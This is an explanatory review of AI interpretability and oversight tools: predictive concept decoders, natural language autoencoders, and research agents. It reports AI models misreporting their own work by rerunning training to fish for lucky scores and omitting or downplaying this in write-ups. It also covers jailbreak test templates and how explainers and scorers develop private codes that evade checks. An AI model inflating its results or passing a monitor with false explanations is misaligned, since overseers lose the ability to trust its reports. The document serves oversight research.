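General models have improved greatly since Transluce first made this case. In 2023, OpenAI found that even GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. By September 2026, the best agent in *SAEScientist-Bench* came close to the experts at choosing features that respond to a concept. General models have also become better at office and research work. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand some work tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a larger set of tasks in October for *We tried to automate Epoch*, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average.

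Tests of hand-built agents don't always use the strongest models. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests agents that look for hidden behaviors, used Claude Haiku 4.5, the same small model that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. The choice of model could matter a lot, because an interpretability agent has to choose experiments, run them carefully and interpret noisy results. Models differed widely in these skills when Prime Intellect gave several of them an open-ended AI research task in 2026.

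Even strong models can fall well short of human researchers, though. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. Their results were compared with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher but still fell short of the human method, which it had probably seen during training.

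Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

The low scores are weak evidence about interpretability agents, because they come from one task, and inventing a training method is a different job from explaining a model. The inflated results are more relevant, since hand-built agents also report on their own experiments. But trained systems can have the same problem. Choi and colleagues got their training data by picking the highest-scoring of many explanations, which is much like picking the luckiest of many training runs. They checked for inflated scores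 by rescoring 100 descriptions on held-out texts, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

General models may soon improve even faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

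Off-the-shelf models limit hand-built agents less than they used to, because the agents benefit from each new model right away. But the models these agents oversee improve at the same time, so Steinhardt's worry about timing remains. An agent that is only as capable as the model it oversees may still miss what that model is doing.

### A new explainer for each model

Rapid progress is also a problem for trained explainers, because developers usually have to retrain them for each subject model. Huang and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the subject model plus a small set of extra weights, and trained it to read that model's activations. A frontier model would therefore need an explainer as large as itself, which is at odds with Steinhardt's hope that overseers can be much smaller than the systems they oversee. The neuron explainer is easier to reuse because it reads texts instead of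 raw activations, but someone would still have to collect the texts and score the descriptions for each new model.

The elicitation work gives some idea of how well a trained assistant transfers to other models. Li and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on all 50 harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on other models. They worked for 98% of the requests on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but for at most 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this transfer may have come from existing jailbreaks, because the investigator's early training used real conversations with chatbots. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the prompts still worked for 88% of the requests on the larger Llama, but for no more than 8% on GPT-4o and none on Claude.

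These results weaken the hope that small groups could oversee the largest developers. All the trained assistants described here were trained on open-weight models. The leading developers keep most of their models' weights and activations private, so outsiders would need their cooperation to train an explainer on those models. A hand-built agent that only sends prompts and reads the replies can work with ordinary customer access.

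### What does good prediction prove?

Another reason to train on checkable tasks, according to Huang and colleagues, is that an assistant that succeeds at one "has necessarily learned something true about the model's internal structure". If the neuron-disabling agent they propose could stop new behaviors without disturbing unrelated ones, it would be unlikely to have done so by luck, because there are so many neurons to choose from. The claim is less convincing when the task is only to predict what a model will do, because an assistant could often predict a refusal from the request alone, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

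Even when the claim is true, it is about what the assistant has learned, and a human overseer sees only the explanation. If the training score depends only on correct predictions, an assistant can score well while giving reasons it didn't use to make them. A model's chain of thought can also give reasons that played no part in its answer.

Predictive Concept Decoders reduce this problem because a person can inspect their short list of concepts, but the separately produced English labels can be confusing. In one example, Llama received a system message suggesting that the user was male, followed by a question about hormonal imbalances. Huang and colleagues list two concepts as relevant to the user's gender, whose labels describe the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis", though neither name appears in the messages. The explainer may have learned that these concepts are associated with men, which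 would be both true and useful, but the names would confuse a person reading the labels.

Steinhardt proposes judging an assistant by how well people can answer new questions about the subject model after using it, so that the score would measure what they have understood. Testing people is too slow for large-scale training, so Steinhardt suggests that another language model could approximate them. This only works if that model responds to explanations as a person would. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator might learn patterns that people can't interpret, and so give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to humans.

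## How is an assistant trained to predict a model's behaviour?

Steinhardt argues for an assistant that learns to study another model by making predictions that a computer can check. The main example so far is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which Transluce released in December 2025 and Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They reason that a system that understands a model's activations should be able to predict what the model will do next. Checking these predictions requires no human labels, so almost any text can serve as training data.

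The system has an encoder that turns the subject model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that uses the list to answer questions in English.

### From an activation to a short list

For each token, the encoder takes the subject model's activation at one layer, a, and computes

E(a) = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned numbers with one row for each concept. Multiplying it by the activation a gives every concept a score, which is high when a points in the same direction as the concept's row. b_enc adds a learned constant to each score, so some concepts become active more easily than others. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_emb holds a second learned vector for each concept. The encoder multiplies the vectors of those k concepts by their scores and adds them up, which is called re-embedding. The result, E(a), is a list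 of numbers that the decoder can take as input in place of a word.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, there were five concepts, and k was 2. The subject model is processing a question about mixing bleach with ammonia, and its activation at one token is (3, 1).

| Concept | Row of W_enc | Constant | Score | After TopK | Vector in W_emb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | (2, 0) |
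| Chemistry | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| Law | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Weather | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Cooking | (−1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 0 | (0, −1) |

The score for danger is (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 3.5. Danger and chemistry score highest, so the encoder keeps them and drops the other three. Re-embedding gives 3.5 × (2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (7, 3), and the decoder receives only these two numbers for this token. Law scored not far below them, but the decoder receives no record of that. If an overseer asked whether the model was worried about the law, the decoder would have to answer from danger and chemistry alone.

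The concept names in the table are only for the reader's benefit. The real encoder's concepts have no names during training.

An SAE picks its features in much the same way, but it is trained to rebuild the original activation from them, whereas this encoder learns concepts that help the decoder make predictions.

The encoder does not receive the overseer's question. If it did, it could compute the answer itself and pass it on as a single "yes" concept, and the list would not show a person where the answer came from. Because the encoder must select concepts before the overseer asks a question, it needs concepts that are useful for many different questions. An overseer can also ask several questions about the same text and compare all the answers with one list.

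### What fits through the bottleneck

The real system has 32,768 concepts and keeps 16 of them for each token. The number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose 16 items from 32,768, which in bits is

log₂ C(32,768, 16) ≈ (16 × 15) − log₂(16!) ≈ 240 − 44 = 196

Picking one concept out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so picking 16 in order takes 240 bits. The order carries no information, so the second term removes the bits used to encode it.

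Each concept also comes with a strength. At 16 bits each, a common size for numbers inside language models, the strengths would add 256 bits to the 196, for a total of 452 bits per token. Llama's full activation of 4,096 numbers would take 65,536 bits in the same format, about 145 times as many.

This is a large cut, but 196 bits is still a lot for one token. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits. The choice of concepts could therefore encode the current token and the ten before it, even without using the strengths. The 196 bits are an upper limit, which the encoder would reach only if it used every combination of concepts equally often. Still, the bottleneck is not narrow enough by itself to stop the encoder from just passing along the text.

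### Training on web pages

Huang and colleagues trained the system to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 144 million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They split each passage into a beginning, a middle and an end, and presented it to Llama as if it were a message from a user. The encoder compresses Llama's activations for the middle of the passage, and the decoder has to predict the end. The decoder, itself a modified copy of Llama, doesn't see the text of the beginning or the middle, so it has to rely on the concepts. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

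L = − Σₜ log p_D(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a₁), …, E(aₘ))

Here the sum runs over s₁ to sₙ, the n tokens at the end of the passage. The activations for the m tokens in the middle are a₁ to aₘ, and p_D is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct token, given the correct tokens before it. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the decoder assigns it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together.

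Only the top 16 concepts affect the decoder's prediction, so a concept that is never among them gets no training signal and can stay unused permanently. The number of concepts in use fell substantially during training until Huang and colleagues added a second loss term that revives unused ones. They also tried giving every row of W_enc the same length, and starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing the number to 16, but neither helped.

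The encoder's concepts became easier to describe as it trained on more text. Huang and colleagues measured this with an automatic score like those used for SAE features, and the score rose at about the same rate for the SAEs they trained for comparison. Some measures stopped improving somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens. SAEs trained to preserve Llama's predictions also leveled off, so the cause may not be specific to this design. Huang and colleagues think further improvement may require a richer training objective or a better architecture.

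### Learning to answer questions about users

Pretraining teaches the decoder to continue web pages, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer questions. They used SynthSys, a dataset about what a model believes about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues built it in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025) from 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. They generated system prompts that reveal one of these values and user messages whose best answer depends on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

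Llama might ignore such a system prompt, so Choi and colleagues inferred its assumptions, which they call its revealed belief, from its replies. They sampled two replies to each pair of prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which value of the attribute Llama seemed to be assuming. They kept an example only if the correct value was the most likely one and was also more likely than with an empty system prompt. The second condition matters because Llama has default assumptions, such as that users live in the United States. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

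Six attributes, including gender, age group and religion, were used only for testing. The main baseline was LatentQA, from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), which reads activations without a bottleneck. Predictive Concept Decoders did worse than LatentQA after short pretraining but about as well after pretraining on 36 million tokens or more, so with enough pretraining the bottleneck reduced performance little on this task. A version with a ready-made SAE as its encoder performed poorly, which suggests that the encoder and decoder need to be trained together.

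Huang and colleagues also tried removing the bottleneck after training, so that the decoder received Llama's raw activations. This improved the results after 18 million tokens of pretraining and made them worse after 36 or 72 million. They take this as a sign that the encoder had learned to pass on more of what the decoder needs. Alternatively, the decoder may have become more specialized in reading the encoder's output, and so worse at reading anything else.

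The filtering leaves only examples in which Llama's belief matches what the system prompt reveals. The test therefore can't distinguish a decoder that reads Llama's belief from one that recovers the prompt.

### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

The next three tests covered situations absent from the fine-tuning data. The first used 50 harmful actions, such as building a bomb or printing fake money, and three templates for disguising the request. "Distractors" is a request for an essay on flowers with one sentence about the harmful action, along with an inspirational platitude and a cookie recipe. "Dream" is a request for the middle of a story in which a student dreams about a lesson on the action. "3 Words" splits the action into separate words and gives them to characters in a storytelling game.

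For each combination, Huang and colleagues sampled replies from Llama until GPT-5-mini judged that a jailbreak had worked, and dropped the few cases where ten attempts failed. They gave the decoder Llama's activations from the prompt, but not from the reply, and asked questions such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" GPT-5-mini judged whether the answer showed awareness of the harmful action. For comparison, they asked LatentQA and Llama itself similar questions. They questioned Llama both by continuing the conversation and by having it read a transcript as an outside observer, each time with and without the jailbroken reply.

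Predictive Concept Decoders did best on average, but the results varied a lot. On Dream, the version with 16 concepts reached 50%, while all other methods stayed below 30%. On 3 Words, the same version showed hardly any awareness until it had pretrained on about 72 million tokens, and removing its bottleneck more than tripled the score. So the information was present in Llama's activations but missing from the 16 concepts, and an overseer who read only the list could not have known that. Allowing 32 concepts at test time improved awareness, but allowing 64 sometimes reduced it, probably because the decoder had never trained on such long lists.

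The scores are also somewhat inflated. The wording of the question affected them a lot, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and reported the best score for each method on each jailbreak. The baselines had the same advantage, but an overseer facing a new jailbreak wouldn't know which wording works best. In Distractors and Dream, the prompt also names the harmful action in plain words, so a decoder could pass by repeating part of the prompt.

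The test with secret hints used the 50 prime-number questions described earlier, and each method answered every question ten times. The decoder without a bottleneck revealed the hint most often, LatentQA came a close second, and asking Llama worked much worse. The decoder with the 16-concept bottleneck had little success before 72 million tokens of pretraining.

Llama did badly partly because the prompt told it not to mention the hint and to "pretend you figured it out yourself". A model that conceals something on instruction is a reasonable test case for oversight, but it isn't the same as a model that misreports its reasoning unprompted. The decoder's answers also draw heavily on the prompt, including the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and the advice to pretend. The test used only prompts with a hint that Llama followed, so it doesn't show how often the decoder would report a shortcut when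 there was none.

The test with injected concepts is more convincing, because the answer appears nowhere in the text. It adapts an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who added concepts to Claude Opus 4's activations and found that the model noticed them about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the same 58 concepts. For each one, GPT-5-mini wrote two similar passages, of which only the first hinted at the concept. For "dog", the first might describe a female with floppy ears who loves chasing toys, and the second a woman with two children who loves chasing her dreams. Huang and colleagues subtracted the activations for the second passage from those for the first to get a direction that represents the concept. They then added this direction to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

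The decoder named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never trained on activations altered in this way. With enough pretraining, the version with 16 concepts matched the one without a bottleneck. The answers were often close but sometimes far off. Injecting "trees" produced an answer about roots, "satellites" produced one about space and astronomy, and "dog" produced one about a virtual assistant.

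Huang and colleagues also checked what a person would learn from the encoder alone. They took the 16 concepts closest to each injected direction and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the labels were relevant. Usually at least one was. The concepts closest to "denim" included one for the words "jeans" and "denim", but those closest to "betrayal" included one for "functionality" and "features". An ordinary SAE gave more relevant labels on average, and Huang and colleagues concede that SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying activations.

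One pattern across these tests favors the bottleneck, at least as a training method. With its bottleneck removed, a Predictive Concept Decoder has the same architecture as LatentQA, and both learned from the same data, but the decoder did better. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the bottleneck forced it to pay attention to finer details. But without the bottleneck there is no list of concepts for a person to check, so these scores don't support the claim that people can audit the decoder's answers.

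### Does the decoder predict the model or the text?

Transluce's announcement describes the training signal as checking predictions against "observed behavior". This is only loosely true of pretraining, where the decoder has to predict the rest of a web page that Llama did not write. Suppose a page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A decoder that interpreted Llama's activations correctly might predict "Canberra", as Llama probably would, and training would penalize it for that. On most pages, Llama's predictions are closer to the actual text, because Llama was also trained to predict web text.

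*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve the question-answering explainers of Karvonen and colleagues. It points out that to predict how a web page continues, an explainer needs information about what the page has already covered, but not much about what the subject model is thinking. Training explainers on text that the subject model had written, which should be a better guide to the model's thinking, brought only a minor improvement. The paper also warns that an explainer's loss can keep falling because the explainer has learned surface patterns in text, without its answers becoming more useful.

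Huang and colleagues tried training the decoder to match the probabilities Llama gives to every possible next token, instead of predicting the actual next token in the web text. The loss for each token became D_KL(p_S ‖ p_D), which measures how far the decoder's probabilities p_D are from Llama's probabilities p_S. This target is closer to Llama's behavior, and they expected it to work better, but the concepts' interpretability stopped improving earlier, so they kept the web text as the target.

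The fine-tuning data fits the original idea better, because Choi and colleagues filtered it using Llama's own replies. But it covers only beliefs about users. The decoder's answers to questions about jailbreaks, hints or refusals are of a kind that no part of its training checked.

### Labels for people, vectors for the decoder

The case for auditing the decoder rests on its list of concepts, but the auditor doesn't see that list in the form the decoder uses. The decoder receives the vectors in W_emb, whose meaning it has learned from millions of tokens of text, while the auditor reads English labels that the labeling pipeline produced from texts where each concept was active. The "Jeff" and "Luis" concepts show how much a label can differ from what the decoder has learned.

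The same problem, which researchers call leakage, affects concept bottleneck models, an older type of network that has to base its predictions on human-defined concepts. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model recognizes men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse.

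*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of one kind, task leakage:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the concept as people understand it, Ĉ is the value the network computes for it, and Y is the answer to be predicted. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if C is the presence of the name "Jeff", it doesn't help predict the user's gender in a conversation without that name. If Ĉ still helps predict it, the concept is leaking.

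Concept strengths make it easier for the encoder to pass the decoder information that the concepts don't describe. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that the strengths in concept bottleneck models carry more information than how likely each concept is to be present, though some leakage remains even when concepts can only be on or off. Training the encoder and decoder together may also encourage leakage, since *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that an explainer and a scorer that learn together can develop private codes.

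An established test for leakage keeps only the concepts that should be irrelevant to a task and measures how much accuracy remains. A similar test could hide every concept whose label seems relevant to the overseer's question. If the decoder still gave the same answer, the labels could not fully describe what it was using.

Huang and colleagues reply that the decoder, a language model, is a "(very rough) proxy for the human". They describe the system as an assistance game, in which one party learns to help another. The encoder learns to pick concepts that the decoder can use, so if the decoder were a person, the encoder would learn concepts that people can use. On this view, the concepts need to summarise Llama's activations well, but they needn't be the activations' true building blocks. Steinhardt, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, similarly argues that sparse features are valuable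 because people can inspect them, not because they separate concepts that a network has mixed together.

The comparison with SAEs suggests that the decoder is a very rough proxy for a human reader. The SAE's labels were more relevant to a human reader, but a decoder working from an SAE did poorly. These results come from different tasks, so they are not conclusive. A language model that answered questions from the written labels alone would be a better proxy, because it would also miss anything the labels left out.

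### Auditing surprising answers

Huang and colleagues tried this kind of audit on the refusals that the decoder had attributed to legal liability. A concept about legal contexts was active, which they consider independent evidence for the decoder's answer because the concept labels and the decoder's answers come from different processes.

But the concept was active almost every time, while the decoder mentioned legal liability only about half the time. So the concept's presence doesn't explain why the decoder gave this answer in some cases and not in others. The label is also so broad that the concept might be active very often when Llama answers harmless requests, which would be useful to check.

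A second audit has better support. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked what concepts other than numbers Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work at Transluce had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, which is evidence that dates help to cause it. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for legal liability, and the announcement calls both findings preliminary.

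### Other training tasks

Huang and colleagues present next-token prediction as only one of the tasks that could train an interpretability assistant. Besides the agent that disables neurons, they propose one that finds where a model represents a given attribute. It would copy part of the model's activations from one text into another and be rewarded according to whether the attribute carried over. For example, if it copied the right part from a conversation with a French user into one with a Japanese user, the model should start quoting prices in euros. Unlike the web-text loss, this reward would depend on what the subject model does.

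They also suggest changes to the encoder, such as letting it combine information from several tokens or layers. The concepts could form statements instead of a plain list, since a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. Steinhardt would also reward assistants for making claims that people can test.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Transluce proposes a training objective that it hopes will be as general for oversight as next-token prediction has been for language models. Transluce wants an assistant to answer questions such as when a model deliberately underperforms and whether the model has a goal it would deny having. In November 2026, Transluce published *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, on predicting how further training will change a model.

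## Can a trained explainer pass its check with false explanations?

Training can only correct the parts of an explanation that affect the verifier's score. If the score depends on only a few words, training does nothing to make the rest true. An explainer's score could then keep rising while most of what it writes is false.

### Two explanations with the same score

Suppose a model reads a recipe: "Whisk two eggs with the sugar, then fold in the flour." An explainer describes the model's activation at the word "flour", and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The real activation is (0.8, 0.6). The second network has learned to use only the topic and the last word.

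| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Adds to the rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A baking recipe | A baking recipe | (0.6, 0) |
| Last word | "flour" | "flour" | (0, 0.8) |
| Number of eggs | Two | Six | Nothing |
| Mixed with the eggs | Sugar | Milk | Nothing |
| First step | Whisking | Melting butter | Nothing |

Both explanations lead to (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance from the real activation is (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.08 for both, so training does not favor A, even though every claim in A is true and three of the five in B are false.

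Dingeto tests for this by changing one claim to a false alternative and measuring how much the score drops:

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here z is the explanation, c is the claim and r is the reconstruction score. If the drop in r is close to zero, a good score is no evidence for the claim. A large drop shows that the second network relies on the claim, but the claim could still be false. Suppose the network has also learned to add (0.1, −0.1) whenever the explanation contains "six eggs". Explanation B would then produce (0.7, 0.7), reducing its error to 0.02. Training would favor "six eggs" even though the recipe has two.

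In that case the two networks share a private code in which "six eggs" stands for something unrelated to eggs, but a human reader would take it literally. The milk and butter in explanation B are false filler around a few informative words, and they don't affect the score. An explainer can also learn phrasing that suits the scorer better than the reader, such as a string of keywords instead of a sentence. Untrained agents also tailor their phrasing to the scorer, like the one that rephrased its explanation 45 times for a slightly higher score.

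### How natural language autoencoders learn

Natural language autoencoders are the clearest test of the objection, because their training scores explanations without requiring anyone to know what an activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* had independently described a similar method in March.

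The system has two parts, both adapted from the subject model. The verbalizer is a full copy. It reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs, without seeing the activation or the original text, and outputs a vector. The loss is the average squared distance between this vector and the real activation:

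L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's explanation and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. If the average error were 0.08, as in the recipe example, and guessing the average gave an error of 0.40, the FVE would be 0.8.

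An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about" at the cut. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer then learned to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. After this warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

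At each step after the warm start, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its explanation. One update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of explanations that gave small errors. The other treats the explanations as fixed and moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to the real activations. Over many steps the two parts adapt to each other, which is how a private code could develop. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

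Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that such text can still misdescribe it. Chalnev's system, for example, turned descriptions back into activations whose closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 95.7% of the time, but the descriptions often had the wrong details. For a passage in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles.

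### Testing for private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting finished explanations and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order.

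Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these losses because both rewrites remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the loss from removing them suggests that the reconstructor had been getting some of its information from false claims, unless the rewrite also removed many true ones.

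The rewriting tests would also miss a code like the one in the recipe example, because "six eggs" still means six eggs in French. To find such codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a new one that had never seen the tested verbalizer's output. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so that every fact in them could be checked, and trained small autoencoders on a model that had read them. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When the new reconstructor scored the explanations, the rate at which claims affected the score fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23% in the parts of the template where codes had formed. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. One code used a detail that the model had not yet reached in the text, so the wording could not have been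 describing the activation.

These were toy systems, and the result may not carry over to large autoencoders trained on ordinary text. But in some of Anthropic's early runs on large systems without the warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen this in runs with the warm start, although they think it would probably happen with enough training.

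### How often are the claims false?

A confabulation is a confident, specific claim that is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and check them against the text. The text supported about 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of royal annals that the passage did not name.

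The rates are worse for the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare each claim with the text the subject model had read. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support ranged from 76% (Gemma-3-27B) to 93% (Qwen2.5-7B). One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was correctly about a person's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

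Some of these claims may be true. Explanations often include guesses about what comes next, which the earlier text may neither support nor contradict. The judge also could not check claims about the model's internal processing.

Lek and colleagues then trained three autoencoders of their own to see how the explanations changed. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Many things change together during training, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, although writing quality also declined.

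The explanations also became more useful as they became less accurate. A model that saw only an explanation could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". During training, the explanations got better at conveying which of the two texts the subject model had read, so they gained real information even though much of their wording was unsupported.

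### Starting from false summaries

In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much an autoencoder's explanations depend on the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what they asked Claude to write.

Two of the experiments were based on Cato the Elder, the Roman senator who kept calling for the destruction of Carthage. One added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. The verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence after the warm start, but stopped entirely within the first 100 of 780 steps of joint training. In the other, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for instance by comparing a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. By the end, 2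 in 1,000 did, and those showed no affection for it. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words about Carthage took up space that the verbalizer could use for something that varied with the activation.

In the third experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the important features of a passage and then write nonsense that was related to them but completely false. For an advertisement about *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still usually quoted a passage's last word correctly.

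After the warm start, a reconstructor given Claude's false descriptions reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary descriptions. Joint training removed almost all of this gap. Zhang and Turner then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the explanations for 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

| Descriptions used for the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
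|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders did almost equally well on the measure that training optimizes, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Most of this difference must come from the warm start, since training on reconstruction raised the rate of plausible claims only slightly in one case and lowered it in the other. The Carthage experiments don't contradict this, because joint training removes text that wastes space, whether true or false, and a false statement can be informative if it varies with the activation.

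In a later experiment, Zhang and Turner replaced Claude's descriptions with the last 64 tokens of each passage. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a new baseline. Its explanations read like imitations of the original text. Given a speech from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it produced a solemn passage about friendship, though it reproduced the last phrase, "it will be better for", several times.

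The study is limited to one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, and it used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. A model judged the claims and was told to give partial credit generously. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of about 0.61. This is further evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth, but it also suggests that explanations from stronger models may be much less confabulated than those from Qwen.

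A low rate of true claims can also be enough for some purposes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which discusses these results, notes that an explanation containing false claims can still help a monitor choose between competing accounts of a model's behavior. The claims that distinguish the accounts have to be true. An overseer who doesn't already have a list of accounts to choose from would get less help.

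### Which words carry the information?

A mostly false explanation can score well partly because the reconstructor relies heavily on the last paragraph. For the warm start, Claude was instructed to finish by describing the final token, and the verbalizers learned to do the same. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) tested Anthropic's autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B, whose explanations usually have three paragraphs. Removing the first two increased the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the last increased it much more. Zhang and Turner also trained an autoencoder using only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. This paragraph may be the least useful part of the explanation for an overseer, who already knows the final token from the transcript.

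Dingeto's claim-changing test supports the same conclusion. In a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changing a specific claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. A related test succeeded only 28% of the time in a control using a topic that the activation was sure to encode. Still, the reconstruction stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and got much worse without the content words, which suggests that it depends more on the general subject than on individual facts.

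*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In an autoencoder for the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of specific claims had no support in the text, yet the reconstructor relied heavily on them. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topic and style.

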